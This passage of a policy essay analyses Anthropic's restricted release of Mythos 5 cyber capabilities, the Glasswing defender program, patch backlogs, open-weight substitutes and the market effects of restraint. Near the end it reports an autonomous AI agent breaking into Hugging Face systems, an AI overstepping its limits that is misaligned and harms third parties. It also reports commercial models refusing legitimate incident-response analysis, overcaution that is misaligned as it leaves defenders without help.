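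- **August 21.** Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code. They received only a list of flaws and suggested fixes, so they could not ask the model to write an attack, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains.
- **October 6.** Security professionals could apply for three tiers of access, described in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

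The lowest tier is now fairly broad and is open to individual researchers and volunteer maintainers who prove their identity. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. The highest tier covers testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Each organization may have at most 25 users in that tier, and the US government helps review every application, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

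Other developers set the deadline for Anthropic's Glasswing program. In Commey's version of a defender-first window, the company ends the window by publishing the weights, which Anthropic did not intend to do. In August, Anthropic described Glasswing as a way to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had ended that head start in writing complete exploits by September, about five months after the program began. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at attacking defended networks in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, so its estimate was slightly too long for these skills.

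VKTR, a technology publication, ran a headline about an unauthorized group reportedly gaining access to Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" days after launch. If the model was Mythos Preview and the group could use it freely, withholding it delayed that group by only a few days.

### How much defenders fixed

The selected defenders found far more flaws than anyone could fix quickly. In a May 22 update, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 severe flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

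Open-source projects were slower to fix bugs. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of them and had reported 530 severe bugs, of which maintainers had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report bugs more slowly because they could not keep up. Anthropic put the average time to fix a severe bug at two weeks, but that average presumably covers only the bugs already fixed, which would tend to be the easier ones.

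The backlog was still large in September, when the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes among 26,153 findings. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. Most of the findings had never reached a maintainer, because people first had to check that they were real.

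Many findings were also less serious than they first appeared. Among the flaws that the ledger lists with ratings from both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A backlog of minor flaws is less alarming, but somebody still has to sort through it to find the serious ones.

Outsiders can check little of this. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers. But without describing any flaw, it could publish how many fixes each group of partners had completed and how long those fixes took.

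Commey's formula shows how much these differences matter. The table assumes a six-month window.

| Defender | Average time to a fix | μ | Chance of a head start, λS = 0.95 | Chance with the foreign route, λS = 2.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer who fixes a bug in two weeks | 2 weeks | 26 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Defender in the earlier example | 3 months | 4 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Open-source projects in the September ledger | About 4.5 years | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

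The last row is a rough estimate, based on maintainers having fixed, in five months, 202 of about 2,300 findings that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn. It is probably too pessimistic, because Anthropic reported many of those findings late in that period and its dashboard shows twice as many fixes. But even if maintainers worked at twice the ledger's rate, their chance of a head start with the foreign route would be only 0.11.

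Glasswing therefore seems to have given a real head start to companies that could repair their own code, and much less of one to volunteer projects. Anthropic reports that business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. They were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for a volunteer, so access to the strongest model was not the main difference between the two groups. Anthropic's later offer of $35 million in credits for open-source security targets the right problem, though the credits pay for model use and not directly for maintainers' time.

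The program's other limit was coverage. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the best tools, but only about 200 organizations were in the program in June. Its reach was wider than its membership, because a repair to Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it. But the program left a private company to decide who would be protected first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

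### Whether withholding is futile

Withholding a model is futile only if an open-weight substitute exists for the same task and the attackers in question can use it. For building exploits, there was no open-weight substitute in April 2026, so it was premature to call the restriction on Mythos Preview futile then. One existed by September, about five months later.

Withholding a model does nothing to a state that already has an equivalent one, and it may deprive that state's targets of a useful defense. Commey concludes that withholding is justified in that case only if it prevents enough misuse by others, or enough irreversible harm, to outweigh what defenders lose.

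The argument also tends to treat each model separately. If a company withholds the dangerous abilities of every new model, casual attackers stay about five months behind the frontier for as long as the lag lasts. The delay helps if defenders use each new model to find and fix flaws during those five months. Otherwise, the same flaws will still be there when attackers eventually get each new ability.

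Commey's simulations suggest that fast substitution weakens but does not eliminate the case for withholding. He compared the four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanent control was best in 25.3% of cases where sophisticated attackers found substitutes most slowly, and in 12.9% of cases where they found them fastest. The level of casual misuse had a larger effect. Permanent control was best in 2.5% of cases with the least misuse and 38.2% of cases with the most. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, permanent control was best in 32.3% of all cases instead of 18.3%.

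Beijing could also lengthen the lag by restricting open releases. According to CNAS, Chinese officials discussed options with companies in July that went as far as barring public release. Under the October draft, however, open releases would get licenses almost automatically, so in December an American company had little reason to expect a longer lag.

### Whether a few months are enough to patch

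Whether a few months are enough depends on how long a fix takes to write, how long users take to install it, and what share of exposed systems it reaches. Glasswing has produced some evidence on how long fixes take to write, but very little on installation time or reach.

Software companies usually give a maintainer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. If the maintainer fixes it sooner, the companies wait about 45 days after the fix so that users can install it. Only flaws reported in the first two months of a five-month window reach the 90-day deadline before the window closes. A defender who finds a flaw in the fourth month may still be waiting for a fix when an open-weight model able to exploit the flaw comes out.

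A fix can also help attackers, because comparing the old and new code shows where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. GLM-5.3 did something similar with Firefox fixes that users had not yet received. Once models like these are public, users who install a fix a month after its release may be more exposed during that month than if nobody had found the flaw.

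Three security organizations wrote in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. That seems right for volunteer projects and for machines that nobody updates. But a few months can be enough to fix flaws in a browser that has paid engineers and updates itself. A delay of that length is therefore enough for some important software but too short for much of the rest, and attackers can choose which to target.

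### Whether restraint sets an example

Restraint sets an example only if another developer holds something back because the first one did. Timing alone cannot prove this, since both developers may be reacting to the same danger or the same government.

The early evidence was discouraging. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra safety tests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of the gpt-oss release, without presenting comparable evaluations. Testing carefully before publication is much easier for a competitor than withholding a model, yet neither company visibly followed OpenAI's example.

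Chinese companies released models more cautiously after Mythos. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and MiniMax offered some of M4's abilities only to approved institutions. They may have learned from Anthropic, but their own models' growing hacking abilities also gave them reason to worry, and MiniMax faced a new Chinese registration rule. Since Mythos had also alarmed Beijing, what Anthropic revealed about the model's abilities may have mattered more than its decision to restrict access. A statement from Z.ai or MiniMax about its reasons would be better evidence than the order of events.

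Restraint can also affect a competitor that does not want to imitate it. DeepSeek, for example, does not loosen its release tiers when a closed model stays off general sale.

### Whether restraint cedes the market

The commercial argument against withholding a model is that customers will move to a Chinese one and stay there. Supporting it requires evidence that customers left because of the restriction and not because of price. It also requires specifying what the company withheld, since keeping the weights private, filtering certain requests and refusing service altogether have very different commercial effects.

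Filters seem to give most customers little reason to leave. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions with Fable 5 never triggered them. Price gives those customers a stronger reason. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens at launch, more than three times the $3 and $15 that Kimi K3 cost a month later.

Filters can seriously hinder people who defend computer systems. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Commey recounts that the company's staff wanted to use AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the leading models they first tried through commercial APIs refused requests containing real attack code. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence private. OpenAI later found that the attack came mainly from one of its own research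 models, which it had not released to the public and had been testing with reduced safeguards.

When a customer moves such work to a private copy of GLM-5.2, the closed provider can no longer monitor it, so an overly strict filter can reduce safety as well as sales. This single incident does not show how many security teams have switched.

Commey argues that a company may restrict a model more than society would want, because selling access is profitable whether or not the restriction protects anyone. A company may also publish too readily, because publishing wins it users while other people suffer the harm from misuse. Anthropic's safety case for restricting Mythos and Moonshot's case for publishing Kimi K3 both coincide with a business interest, so neither company's word is enough to justify its decision.

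Commey proposes two ways to avoid turning defenders away in an emergency. A provider could offer a closely logged emergency mode to responders it has already identified, or an organization could keep a vetted model on its own machines. Anthropic's lowest access tier now covers incident response and malware analysis. But two days is a long time to wait during an attack, so a hospital or software company would need to apply before an attack happens.
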